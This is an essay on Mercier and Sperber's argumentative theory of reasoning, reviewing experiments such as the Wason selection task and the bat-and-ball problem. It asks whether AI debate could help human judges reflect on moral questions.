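# The argumentative theory of reasoning and the case for AI debate on moral questions

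## What the theory claims and the question it raises about AI debate

The argumentative theory of reasoning, which the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber set out at length in 2011, holds that human reasoning evolved mainly so that people could persuade one another and judge one another's attempts at persuasion. AI debate is a procedure from AI safety research in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge, often a person, picks the winner. If Mercier and Sperber are right about how people argue and listen, a human judge might well think better after hearing two opposed AI systems than after thinking alone. It is much less clear whether this benefit would extend to moral questions.

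The theory tries to explain why people reason worse than the usual view of reasoning would predict. On that view, which Mercier and Sperber trace back to Descartes and the ancient Greeks in *Why do humans reason?*, reasoning exists to improve a person's own beliefs and decisions, partly by correcting the mistakes of quick intuition. But since the 1960s psychologists have watched people fail simple logical tasks. They have also found that people who reason about a conclusion they already hold tend to rationalise it rather than correct the mistake.

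### Two problems that people get wrong alone

The Wason selection task, which Peter Wason published in 1968, is the most widely used task in the psychology of reasoning. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show a D, a K, a 3 and a 7. The experimenter states the rule that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other, then asks the participant which cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule holds for these four.

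The answer is the D and the 7. A D with anything but a 3 behind it breaks the rule, and so does a 7 with a D behind it. The K is irrelevant because the rule concerns only cards with a D. The 3 is also irrelevant, though people are tempted to choose it, because the rule doesn't require a D behind every 3.

Few people choose the right cards. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, pooled 228 experiments, 104 of them with abstract rules like this one. Among participants who made one of the four standard selections, 39% chose the D and the 3, 36% chose the D alone, and 19% chose correctly. The 19% overstates how many people succeed, because it leaves out everyone who picked any other combination. In one experiment with 351 participants, for which Ragni and colleagues list every selection, about 6% were right, and Mercier and Sperber put the usual figure at around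 10%. People did much better when the rule concerned what is permitted, as in "if a person is drinking beer, then the person must be over 19", with 64% of the standard selections correct. People seem to see easily that they should check the beer drinker and the under-age customer.

The other problem needs only primary-school arithmetic. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? Most people think of 10 cents, and many stop there. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10, and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10, and the ball costs 5 cents.

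Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, made the bat-and-ball problem the first item of a three-question test. Participants who gave the correct answer, 5 cents, had often written 10 cents first and crossed it out, but nobody had changed 5 cents to 10. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of people would solve the problem, and those who answered 5 cents guessed 62%. Both guesses were far too high, since a meta-analysis of 118 studies, cited in the essay *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, found that 32% of participants solved it. Frederick's respondents did much better on a problem with the same structure but numbers that suggest a wrong answer less readily. In that problem, a banana and a bagel together cost 37 cents, and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. So the bat-and-ball problem is hard largely because a wrong answer comes to mind easily.

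People also defend that answer. *The perks of having second thoughts*, from CUHK Business School, describes an experiment in which Andrew Meyer and Frederick scaled the prices up a hundredfold. They told one group that a bat cost $100 and a ball $10, and asked another group to work out the prices from the usual clues. Most of the second group arrived at $100 and $10. The researchers then asked everyone whether those two prices differ by $100. Hardly anyone who had been given the prices thought so, but three-quarters of the people who had produced them tried to argue that they did. Those people had already made an error, so they may have been weaker at arithmetic than the other group. But they were most of those who tried the problem, and weak arithmetic alone can hardly explain so large a gap.

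### Inference, reasoning and the theory

To explain results like these, Mercier and Sperber distinguish inference from reasoning, which people ordinarily treat as the same thing. In psychology, inference is any process that produces a new belief, expectation or plan from information the mind already holds. Nearly all of it is unconscious. A person who assumes her keys are still in the pocket where she put them hasn't considered any reasons for thinking so. Reasoning, in the theory's narrow sense, is consciously finding or weighing reasons for a conclusion, as when somebody asks whether a candidate's economic policies are a good reason to vote for him.

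In *Replies to Critics*, Mercier and Sperber (2019) class the pull towards 10 cents, or towards the D and the 3, as intuitive inference. Their theory is about what happens when a person who feels that pull starts looking for reasons, not about where the pull comes from. They hold that every argument ultimately rests on an intuition that its conclusion follows from its premises, so they don't treat reasoning as a separate faculty standing over intuition. For example, most people find "I think, therefore I am" convincing at once, though philosophers still dispute why it should be.

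Mercier argues in a 2016 review, *The Argumentative Theory*, that reasoning is for exchanging arguments. In this view, people are biased and lazy when they produce arguments, but when they judge other people's arguments they are demanding, and objective enough to accept a good one even if they dislike its conclusion.

Mercier's example is a couple choosing a flat. Sarah prefers one in Soho, and Martin prefers one in Brooklyn. Since Sarah will not give way just because Martin says so, he has to offer reasons: the rent is lower, and his commute would be shorter. He does not offer reasons for living in Soho, because they would not help persuade her. This is myside bias, the tendency to find reasons for what one already believes, which psychologists often call confirmation bias. It looks like a defect in someone trying to discover the truth alone, but it is what one would expect in someone trying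 to convince another person.

The laziness has a similar explanation. Sarah replies that her own commute would be longer, and Martin answers that she travels to work only twice a week, while he goes in every weekday. He could have worked out this answer before he spoke, but she might have raised any of a dozen other objections, and it takes less effort to wait for the one she picks. Sarah has reason to be careful as a listener, because she could be misled by accepting poor arguments or miss things worth knowing by rejecting good ones. Mercier and Sperber build their evolutionary case on this benefit to both speakers and listeners.

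If this is right, it explains why people fail when they reason alone. A person who has thought of 10 cents looks for reasons to support that answer, soon finds one that seems good enough, and has nobody there to object. The theory predicts that the person will do better when someone disagrees, and on problems of this sort a single group member with the right answer does nearly always persuade the rest. But Mercier adds the condition that the people arguing must share some interest in being right.

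### AI debate and why it might help with moral questions

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two systems see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues leave for experiments to test. To learn whether the opponent adds anything, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, which goes back to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). In consultancy, a single AI system argues for an assigned answer, which may be right or wrong, and the judge questions it before deciding. *Humans Correct Their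 Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gave both procedures the same number of rounds, so the main difference was whether an opposing system or the judge did the challenging.

Irving and colleagues use a question about where to go on holiday to show what an opponent can contribute. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The first system then points out that her passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. At each step the judge might have thought the question was settled, because she did not know, or had forgotten, the next relevant fact.

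Moral decisions go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to move her father into a care home. He has dementia and wants to stay in his own house, but she is exhausted and leans towards the move. If she thinks it over alone, she will mostly find reasons in favour, and Mercier notes that solitary reasoning can give people excuses for morally dubious conduct. A single AI adviser that argued for the move might be right, but she would hear only the objections she thought of herself. If two advisers argued opposite sides, one would have every reason to stress her father's refusal, and the other to stress the night he left the gas on. She would judge arguments instead of producing them, and Mercier and Sperber hold that people reason best when they do this. She would still make the decision, and the advisers' purpose would be to help her with moral reflection, which means examining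 and revising one's moral views in the light of reasons, facts and other cases.

AI debate only partly resembles ordinary argument. Sarah and Martin each argue and listen, and both want a flat they can live in. AI debaters try to win, and the judge may have no chance to argue back. The theory therefore gives some grounds for hope about AI debate, but we can't use it to predict how well a given form of debate will work.

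### Three classes of question

What an argument can achieve depends on what the listener is able to check, and for that the kind of question matters.

Some questions have a *demonstrable answer*, meaning that people who did not find the answer themselves can recognise it as right once someone explains it. Frederick describes the solution to the bat-and-ball problem, for example, as easy to understand when explained, and anyone who doubts it can check that 5 cents plus $1.05 makes $1.10. Psychologists who study groups call such problems intellective tasks and place them at one end of a scale. At the other end are judgmental tasks, which are matters of evaluation or taste.

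Even when an answer is demonstrable, some people may not accept it until they get the right explanation. Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) discusses another of Meyer and Frederick's experiments, in which the page gave the answer and asked people to write it in the blank. 23% still got it wrong. The economist who wrote the post wonders whether some of them were joking, but doubts that this explains the result. The page gave no argument for the answer, though, so a puzzle about a horse trader is more instructive. The trader buys a horse and sells it at a profit, then buys the same horse back for more than he sold it for, and sells it at a profit again. In working out his total profit, many people subtract an imaginary loss on the repurchase. In an experiment by Laura Macchi and Maria Bagassi, which Mercier and Sperber discuss in their replies to critics, people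 who had made this mistake did not change their minds when they saw the correct solution. They needed an explanation that dealt with the supposed loss.

Other questions have a *known answer that is not demonstrable in the discussion*. The experimenter can look it up in a record or an expert source, but the judge cannot verify it from anything the debaters say. Carro and colleagues asked people about little-known technologies. One item asked whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market, which is the correct answer, or was a matter of exploratory research. A judge who does not know the history can ask which account is more coherent and which debater dodges the other's points, but no step in either argument lets her verify that one account is true. Debate can still help, and in this experiment it raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Debaters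 may also cite sources, as they do in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), though the judge must then decide how far to trust them. Irving and colleagues give the extreme case of a coin that nobody ever uncovers, where two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether it landed heads.

Finally, some questions have *no agreed answer*, such as the daughter's question about her father. Researchers do run AI debates on such questions. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used 145 subjective scenarios, which have no answer key for scoring the judge. A question with no agreed answer may still have a right one. Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have right answers, and a person can believe that they do while admitting that no authority could settle the daughter's question to everybody's satisfaction.

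Real moral problems also tend to contain questions of the other kinds. There are records of how often people in the father's condition injure themselves at home. If the daughter believes that her own refusal should count in the same circumstances, an adviser can show her that this is hard to reconcile with ignoring his. An AI debate might help her with both points and still leave her to choose between his safety and his wishes.

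The best-known support for the argumentative theory comes from problems with demonstrable answers, where a group that changes its answer from 10 cents to 5 has clearly improved. Most experiments on AI debate also score the judge against a known answer. With the daughter's decision, a researcher can record that she changed her mind or feels more certain, but neither shows that she reflected well. The central question is therefore whether the evidence from psychology and AI debate supports using AI debate as an aid to moral reflection, or only for questions whose answers somebody can check.

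## The evolutionary argument and its rivals

The evolutionary argument is about the function of reasoning in the biological sense, which Mercier and Sperber define as an effect of a trait that explains why the trait evolved and persisted. A trait can have several functions. People both walk and run on their feet, for example, but resting the whole sole on the ground suits walking better, which is strong evidence that walking is the foot's main function. Similarly, people sometimes use reasoning to correct their own mistakes, and this may have helped them survive, but Mercier and Sperber think the main function of reasoning is argument, because its strengths and weaknesses fit that use best.

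### How argument can pay both speaker and listener

The argument starts with communication in general, among animals as well as people. Senders would stop sending signals if they gained nothing, and receivers would stop attending to them if they lost by it, so communication lasts only if both sides benefit on the whole. Dishonest senders threaten this because they gain by misleading others. A few signals are reliable in themselves, but most of what people tell one another has no such guarantee. For example, only a strong peacock can sustain a large tail, and nobody can falsely say "I am not mute" aloud.

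So listeners need *epistemic vigilance*, the abilities that guard them against misinformation. They judge the speaker, and even three-year-olds give some weight to a speaker's competence. Between the ages of three and six, children also learn to distrust speakers who mean harm. Listeners also check what the speaker says against what they already believe. They can safely reject a message that conflicts with their beliefs, but listeners who always did this would seldom learn from others that they were wrong.

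Suppose a woman tells her neighbour that the footbridge is about to give way. He crossed it yesterday, and he doesn't think she knows much about bridges. She isn't an engineer, so she can't cite her expertise, but she can start from things he already accepts. He knows that the river flooded on Tuesday, and he once told her that the last flood had loosened the posts. If he keeps both beliefs, it is harder for him to go on thinking the bridge is safe than to admit that it may not be. He can check this reasoning without trusting her any more than before.

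Both gain, because he stays out of the river and she gets help with the repairs. Mercier and Sperber conclude that the capacities to produce and to judge such arguments could evolve together. In their reply to commentators, they describe a kind of arms race in which listeners who check for coherence give speakers a reason to display it, and speakers who display it, sometimes dishonestly, give listeners a reason to check more carefully.

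Sterelny, in *Why reason?*, contrasts this with the standard view, on which people first became better at thinking alone and only later began to reason together. There is hardly any direct evidence for either history, because arguments leave no fossils. Mercier and Sperber's strongest evidence about early humans is that anthropologists keep finding people who argue in small-scale societies today. They know that critics may call their account a just-so story, so they rest the case on whether people now reason as we would expect if reasoning had evolved for argument.

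### Intuitions about reasons

If arguments ultimately rest on intuition, something in the mind must supply the intuitions, and Mercier and Sperber propose that it is a specialised mechanism, one of many like those for recognising faces or working out what somebody means. Given a possible reason and a possible conclusion, it produces a sense of how strongly the reason supports the conclusion, if at all. When the neighbour hears that the posts are loose, he senses, without applying a rule of logic, that this is a reason to doubt the bridge. He thinks deliberately only when he puts several such steps together or decides whether to accept where they lead.

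The proposed mechanism is specialised in that it deals only with reasons, though these can be about any subject, including bridges, rents or God. Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford, in *The enigma is not entirely dispelled*, accept that reasoning is a type of intuition but ask in what sense, if any, it is a module, meaning a mental mechanism dedicated to one task. Sterelny and the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes also criticised the modular approach. Mercier and Sperber replied in *Why a modular approach to reason?* that the usual objections work against the philosopher Jerry Fodor's idea of a module, but not against others that psychologists and biologists have found useful. Even if they are wrong about modules, their main claim could still hold, because in the 2011 article they tested a hypothesis about what reasoning is for and left the details of the mechanism open.

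### What the theory predicts, and what else predicts it

The argumentative theory predicts that people who want to persuade will favour their own side, and that they will reason best when someone disagrees with them. This bias should largely disappear when people judge arguments without a position of their own to defend, because it doesn't help a listener who only wants to be well informed. If the members of a group all agree from the start, nobody refutes their arguments, so discussion should make them more extreme. People who expect to have to defend a decision should drift towards the one that is easiest to justify, even when it isn't the best.

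Mercier and Sperber concede that most of these predictions also follow from other theories. Almost any account of reasoning allows that people can argue competently. Some psychologists attribute myside bias to limited working memory, because holding an alternative in mind takes effort. Mercier and Sperber answer that people readily find flaws in claims they dislike, though this takes at least as much effort. In a commentary printed with the 2011 article, Drew Khlentzos and Bruce Stevenson point out that groups have more information and more hypotheses to choose from, which might be enough to explain their success. This explanation is less convincing for a puzzle like the four cards, where everyone starts with all the facts, but other people's suggestions could still help.

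Mercier and Sperber's theory stands apart in predicting that people are more critical when judging other people's arguments than when producing their own. If reasoning existed to correct a person's own beliefs, we would expect people to be hardest on their own arguments.

Mercier and Sperber are less clear about when confirmation bias should appear. At first they predict it only in argumentative situations, but later they write that finding it only there would count against their theory. The two statements are compatible if people who reason alone about an opinion are usually preparing for a future argument, as Mercier and Sperber believe. But the theory then fits bias both in company and in solitude, so finding it in either setting is only weak evidence for the theory.

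The psychologist Ira Noveck later asked Mercier and Sperber what would falsify their theory. In their 2019 replies, they said that evidence of a deep bias against good reasons that challenge people's views would falsify it. Their case would also weaken if myside bias turned up throughout human cognition and not only in reasoning, because the bias would then need no special explanation.

### Justifying oneself to others

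Mercier and Sperber broadened the theory in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017). They ask why no other animal evolved reason if it is so useful, and why people produce so much carefully reasoned nonsense if it is so reliable. They now hold that people give reasons to justify themselves as well as to convince others, and that listeners evaluate both kinds of reasons. Martin argues for the flat in Brooklyn before the couple choose. If they move there and hate it, he may bring up the rent and his commute again, this time to show that the choice was sensible. Mind Hacks' *The Enigma of Reason (review)* (2017) goes further and says the purpose of reasoning is to justify rather than to inquire.

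An experiment with chocolates, which Mercier and Sperber discussed in 2011, illustrates how the need for a justification can affect a choice. One chocolate was shaped like a cockroach, weighed two ounces and was worth two dollars. The other was shaped like a heart, weighed half an ounce and was worth 50 cents. Although 54% of participants thought they would enjoy the heart more, 68% chose the cockroach. Size and price are easier to give as reasons than disgust is. Mercier and Sperber call the cockroach the wrong choice. Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran, in *Reasoning as deliberative in function but dialogic in structure and origin*, reply that when our ancestors faced a choice of this sort, the person who reasoned would have done better. If so, following reasons could have benefited people directly, whether or not they had anyone to convince.

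The theory gives reasoning two social functions instead of one, so it covers nearly every occasion on which people give reasons to others. This makes the theory harder to refute, but it still has testable consequences. If people choose badly because they want a justification, they should choose even worse when told that they will have to account for the choice. According to Mercier and Sperber, they should choose better when distracted, and other animals should not make the same mistakes.

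Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb, who study decision making, report that asking people to justify a choice to others strengthened the attraction effect, in which an option looks better because a clearly worse version of it is also on offer. Mercier and Sperber would expect this. But the effect vanished when the experimenters prompted people to think about regret, which Connolly and Reb describe as a demand to justify the decision to oneself. Mercier and Sperber reply that avoiding regret need not involve arguments and so isn't reasoning as they define it. Their reply is consistent, but it leaves room for a person to improve her decisions alone, through reflection that the theory does not cover. The daughter deciding about her father's care probably does a good deal of this.

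### Why people would change their minds

In response to the 2011 article, Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran object that a faculty for persuading others seems to give nobody a reason to be persuaded. If reasoning serves persuasion, they argue, a discussion should make people quicker and cleverer at defending what they already believe, but not willing to give it up. Yet the theory's best evidence is that people in groups do change their minds, often for the better. Khlentzos and Stevenson likewise ask how a group could reach the truth if its members' reasoning is devoted to defending their first intuitions.

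The case of the flat illustrates the difficulty. If Martin reasons in order to live in Brooklyn, he will treat Sarah's point about her commute only as an obstacle to get round, and she will do the same with his points. By the end of the evening, they should have better arguments than they had at dinner but be no closer to agreement.

Mercier and Sperber consider this a misunderstanding, which they attribute partly to how much they had written about producing arguments. They insist that reasoning evolved both to persuade and to evaluate, and that everybody does both. The two also depend on each other. If good arguments never persuaded listeners, speakers would gain nothing by arguing, and natural selection would not have favoured the ability to do it.

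This answers part of the objection. It shows that arguing could evolve only among people whom good arguments sometimes persuade, but not that good arguments will persuade someone with a position to defend. The neighbour had no stake in the bridge being safe, but Martin has a stake in Brooklyn. Mercier and Sperber themselves write that people with an opinion to defend treat opposing arguments from the start as something to rebut. During a dispute, then, a person's wish to persuade conflicts with their wish to be well informed, and the evolutionary argument alone doesn't establish which is stronger.

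Their condition about shared interests has to settle this. If Sarah and Martin would both suffer from choosing a bad flat, Martin loses little by conceding a good point and may lose a lot by ignoring it. Two politicians in front of an audience are in the opposite position. So the theory predicts that Sarah and Martin will change their minds and the politicians will be stubborn, which is sensible but more modest than the claim that people reason well when they argue. It is also a prediction only if researchers decide beforehand how far the interests coincide. If they infer a shared interest whenever a group improves, no result could count against the theory.

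Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran suggest an alternative that explains the changes of mind more easily. Drawing on the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky, they treat reasoning as conversation turned inwards. A person raises objections and answers them, as two people would, in order to reach conclusions. If reasoning serves that purpose, it is unsurprising that people also reach better conclusions by talking. Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran admit that myside bias is a weak point for their account, because someone who wants the right conclusion has no reason to search only for support for her own view. Mercier and Sperber add that a programmer who wanted a computer to reason by itself would hardly make it argue with itself. They take the back-and-forth of private thought as a sign that reasoning originated in argument.

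This objection matters less for AI debate than for ordinary argument, because the debaters do the persuading and the judge only has to listen. A judge with nothing to defend is close to the disinterested listener Mercier and Sperber have in mind. The daughter doesn't fit that description because she already leans towards the care home.

### Thinking, showing off and taking sides

Several commentators accepted that reasoning began in argument but disputed how people have used it since. Jonathan Evans, a psychologist of reasoning, thinks that people later began using it to think about the future. Since 1945, he notes, politicians have held back from using their most powerful weapons, presumably because they could foresee the result. Learning from past successes would not have been enough. Mercier and Sperber reply that such foresight may owe more to imagination than to reasoning, though they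 do not rule out that solitary reasoning also brings benefits. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because both sides accept that people can think usefully alone. Mercier and Sperber want to explain why people thinking alone so often make an advocate's mistakes.

Jean-Louis Dessalles, a cognitive scientist, asks what a speaker gains by arguing. Better shared knowledge is good for the group, but natural selection works on individuals. He proposes that people argue to show that they can catch lies and errors, which raises their standing. He observes that the commentators on the article would be less eager to contribute if the journal left out their names. Mercier and Sperber answer that a speaker gains whenever she gets the listener to believe something that suits her. They add that people who wanted to impress would polish their arguments, but people tend to offer the first one that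 might work. The reply is good, but the gain it describes does not depend on the speaker being right.

The psychologist David Pietraszewski suggests that people agree and disagree partly to show whose side they are on. If so, a listener should care as much about who is arguing as about what they say. Mercier and Sperber grant that people use reasons this way, but they point out that a political badge also shows whose side someone is on, and conclude that the ability to signal allegiance is not part of reasoning. They also report an experiment of Mercier's in which people seemed to judge equally strong arguments alike whether they trusted or distrusted the source. But they add that a party member may privately see the force of an argument and still reject it in public. Even if they are right to separate the two abilities, a listener in a dispute about abortion has both, and an observer who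 sees her reject an argument can't easily tell which one led her to do so.

Christopher Wolfe, a psychologist who studies written arguments, raises the most direct objection to the evolutionary argument. In his experiments, readers rated writers more highly and agreed with them more when they presented the other side and rebutted it. If one-sidedness makes people less persuasive, it can hardly have evolved to persuade. Mercier and Sperber reply that writing an essay is as far from everyday arguing as writing a novel is from everyday speech. In conversation, a speaker can wait for an objection and answer it then. This reply seems right, if limited, and it implies that people argue worst when they have to make their whole case before anyone can respond.

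### Argument as a learned skill

All these accounts are attempts to explain why people evolved an ability to reason. Other researchers think people largely learn to reason from one another. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes holds that humans inherit a simple "starter kit" and use it to build what she calls cognitive gadgets, ways of thinking that they pass on through culture. Dutilh Novaes similarly argues that deduction developed out of practices of arguing with others. Massolo and Traversi link these two views in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* (2025). They found that students judged syllogisms better in groups than alone, and they think this fits theories of the social origins of reasoning. But groups should do better whether their members inherited or learned the ability to argue, so such results cannot show which explanation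 is right.

Evidence about children and teaching is more relevant. Deanna Kuhn, a developmental psychologist, had young adolescents argue with one another electronically over several months and study the transcripts. At first they mostly stated their own views, but later they addressed their opponents' claims and rebutted them. They also wrote better essays on a new topic than similar pupils at the same school. Mercier and Sperber think much of what such training improves is knowledge about arguments, and that people can argue well without this knowledge, just as they can speak fluently without knowing what a verb is.

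Cathal O'Madagain, a critic of the 2017 book, gives the example of a child who says "everybody else is doing it" and a parent who explains why that is a poor reason. Mercier and Sperber agree that children pick up arguments from others, but think a child must already have some sense of what a good reason is to know when a new argument applies. They note that adults in many societies rarely explain themselves to children, yet an experiment found that young Maya children could tell some strong arguments from weak ones. They concede that in experiments of this kind, a child may respond to the premise as useful information without seeing it as a reason for anything.

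Culture probably contributes a good deal on either view, and Mercier and Sperber say they keep an open mind about how much. This matters to anyone who wants to rely on human judges, because most adults should be fairly able to evaluate arguments if the ability is mainly inherited. If it is mainly learned, it will vary with upbringing and practice, and we may learn little about other people from an experiment on university students.

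### From function to reliability

Mercier and Sperber use people's successes and failures in experiments to infer that reasoning evolved for the exchange of arguments. Even if they are right, this function doesn't show that people can be trusted to judge arguments well, including moral ones, because it isn't further evidence of the performance it was inferred from. It might support a guess about how people would perform in a new case, if that case resembles the conditions in which the ability evolved.

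Natural selection also favours an ability that helps on average, even if it sometimes fails badly. For example, a listener might hear a hundred arguments, 95 about everyday matters, where she judges nine in ten correctly, and five about subjects on which she does no better than chance. She would be right about 88 times. If she judged the five as well as the rest, she would be right 90 times, and unless those five mattered a great deal, the difference would hardly affect how well she and her children did in life. Mercier and Sperber think people mostly argue about things like who left the door open, whether to walk or take the bus, and whether John was lying or mistaken. They describe reasoning in order to improve laws as very rare.

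The subject also matters because a listener's check on an argument is only as good as her intuitions about what supports what and the beliefs she checks it against. People who misjudge a bridge find out, but on other subjects they may discover their mistakes late or never. Geologists who argued against Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift in the early twentieth century reached the wrong conclusion, which Mercier and Sperber attribute to the state of knowledge at the time, not to poor reasoning. When a problem has no provable solution, they expect good arguments to win but do not promise that the truth will. Since Mercier thinks people judge moral arguments by their own moral intuitions, an argument might show someone that two of her views conflict without changing a prejudice that everyone around her shares.

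The theory also does not imply that listeners are safe with every speaker. The psychologists John Opfer and Vladimir Sloutsky object that an emotional appeal takes less effort than a sound argument and often persuades better. Mercier and Sperber answer that such appeals serve the speaker and not the listener, so listeners who care about being well informed do better to weigh the reasons. They accept, though, that a speaker can mislead people with an invalid argument or make arguments they cannot follow. In the arms race they describe, the speakers and listeners were the same people in different roles, so neither could get very far ahead. That arms race did not include AI systems that argue much better than any human being. A second system of equal skill on the other side may protect the judge, but only experiments with AI debaters can show whether it does.

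## Experiments on people producing and judging arguments alone

The argumentative theory predicts that people are stricter with other people's arguments than with their own. Psychologists can test this by studying one person at a time, asking her to produce an argument and then to judge someone else's.

### One-sided and shallow reasons

The evidence about producing arguments is older and fairly consistent. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2015) cites two classic works. The education researcher David Perkins reported in 1985 that many people who had to justify their views could only produce arguments that made "superficial sense". In 1991 Deanna Kuhn reported that people failed to offer genuine evidence. For example, someone who says children do badly at school because their parents ignore their homework has described how this might happen but given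 no evidence that it does.

People also look for reasons mainly on their own side. Mercier describes an experiment in which participants guessed which of two paintings others would prefer, then used titles to choose which reviews to read. They tended to pick reviews that seemed likely to favour the painting they had guessed. A taste for careful thinking may do little to prevent this. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* cites a study by Macpherson and Stanovich in which such a taste was unrelated to how many arguments people produced for and against their own opinions. The paper also notes that research on this question conflicts.

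People can easily produce reasons even for views they do not hold. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked people how far they agreed with moral statements, such as that it is morally reprehensible to act in ways that might harm the innocent. They then used sleight of hand to reverse some of the answers and asked people to defend them. More than half often missed the switch and gave coherent, detailed arguments for the opposite of what they had said. *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* describes another experiment, in which the experimenters told participants the correct but surprising answer to a reasoning problem. When these participants had to convince someone else, none of them mentioned that they were relying on an expert, and they made up bad arguments instead.

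### Selective laziness

It is harder to show that people judge arguments more strictly than they produce them, because the arguments they hear may be worse than their own. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues solved this by having people judge their own arguments without knowing the arguments were theirs.

The participants were 237 Americans, who answered five short logic problems online. Each problem had an unstated premise and five possible answers. Participants chose an answer to each and explained it. They then saw the problems again, each with a reminder of their own answer and a different answer that supposedly came from another participant, along with that person's explanation. They could then change their minds.

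On the fourth problem, the reminder was false. If a participant had answered wrongly, the screen showed the right answer as hers and her real answer and explanation as a stranger's. If she had answered correctly, it showed the most common wrong answer as hers. The researchers later described the trick and asked participants whether they had noticed it. They excluded everyone who said yes, although most of those people could not say which problem it had been used on.

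In a second experiment, 174 people gave a quick, intuitive answer before writing their explanations. The last three rows of the table cover only people who had not noticed the swap.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had noticed the swap | 53% | 46% |
| Rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when it supported a wrong answer | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected it when it supported the right answer | 41% | 43% |

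Writing the explanations did little to correct the quick answers. In the second experiment, 141 people kept their answer while justifying it and 23 changed it, and participants were about as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one. When they thought the same explanations were a stranger's, they rejected more than half, and rejected bad ones more often than good ones. Practice does not explain the improvement, because participants' average score had stayed at 2.9 out of 5 when they saw each problem a second time to write their explanations.

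One reason for caution is that people who had solved the problem were more likely to notice the swap, so leaving out those who noticed removed many of the better reasoners. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* also points out that a sceptic could conclude that some of those who missed the swap were not paying much attention. But inattention alone would not make them reject bad arguments more often than good ones.

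People may also have rejected the argument out of loyalty to the answer they thought was theirs. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* describes a similar swap with estimates of life expectancy, in which participants gave more weight to a figure falsely attributed to them than to their own earlier estimate. Such loyalty could explain many of the rejections, but it could not alone explain why people rejected bad arguments more often than good ones. That difference might also arise because participants who were shown their own bad argument saw the right answer alongside it, labelled as theirs. Recognising that this answer was right may have helped them as much as finding the flaw in the argument.

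The experiments therefore support the predicted asymmetry, but the participants were not very good judges. They rejected about four in ten of their own sound arguments and accepted about a third of the unsound ones. The same team ran both experiments, and there seem to be no independent replications.

Trouche and colleagues think that people are lenient with an argument because they agree with its conclusion, whether or not the argument is their own. This fits earlier research on syllogisms, in which people who agreed with a conclusion were worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. If they are right, someone who only listens to arguments may not judge them all strictly. The daughter who leans towards the care home would examine the case against it closely but might accept a weak argument for it.

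### A stranger's argument on paper

In four earlier experiments, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (*Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, 2014) asked whether people change their minds because of an argument or because of the confidence of the person making it. The two are hard to separate in conversation, since the person with the right answer is often also the most confident.

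The first experiment tested printed arguments, with no speaker present. The researchers recorded people explaining their answers to the bat-and-ball problem and two similar puzzles, then printed some of the explanations. They chose sound explanations of the right answer and explanations of the tempting wrong one, roughly matched in length and without phrases like "it's obvious" or "I guess". Then 42 students in Paris solved the puzzles, reading a printed explanation from an unnamed participant after each one. In 18 of the 40 cases (45%) where a student had the wrong answer and read an argument for the right one, the student switched to the right answer. No student switched in the 35 cases where they had the right answer and read an argument for the wrong one.

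The second experiment also measured how confident people were before they read the argument. The researchers told 215 participants, recruited online, that Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at Patrick, and that Paul is married and Patrick is not. They then asked whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The correct answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is not, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that they cannot tell, because they do not know whether Linda is married.

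Of the 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer for the usual reason, 65 (39%) switched after reading an argument for the right one, and 62 of those could then justify their new answer. None of the 19 who had understood the puzzle switched away from the right answer. Confidence in the wrong answer made no clear difference, as 42% of the more confident half switched and 36% of the less confident half did. But people who were surer of their reason for it were more likely to switch.

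Three follow-up tests, with 204 people, ruled out simpler explanations:

- Showing everyone both arguments gave similar results. Of the 50 people with the usual wrong answer, 21 switched.
- The researchers changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another married person, which nobody can determine from the facts given. The argument for "yes" was now unsound though it sounded much the same, and only one of the 26 people with the right answer accepted it.
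- The researchers replaced the arguments they had picked with five chosen at random for each side. 41 of 83 people switched to the right answer and none of 20 switched away from it.

The changed question is the best evidence here that people were judging the argument's logic. If the argument had persuaded them by its wording or confident tone, it should have worked just as well when the logic no longer held.

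### Confidence in face-to-face groups

Written arguments convey little of the arguer's confidence, so the last two experiments put people in groups. In the third experiment, Swiss students tried the puzzle about Linda alone, discussed it in groups of three to five, and then tried new versions alone. Of the 87 students analysed, 19 (22%) were right at first and 55 (63%) were right after discussion. All 11 groups with at least one correct member adopted that member's answer, including four where the correct member was not the most confident. Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins". The researchers had excluded one group that rejected a correct member's answer because its members argued, reasonably, that a widower might be neither married nor unmarried.

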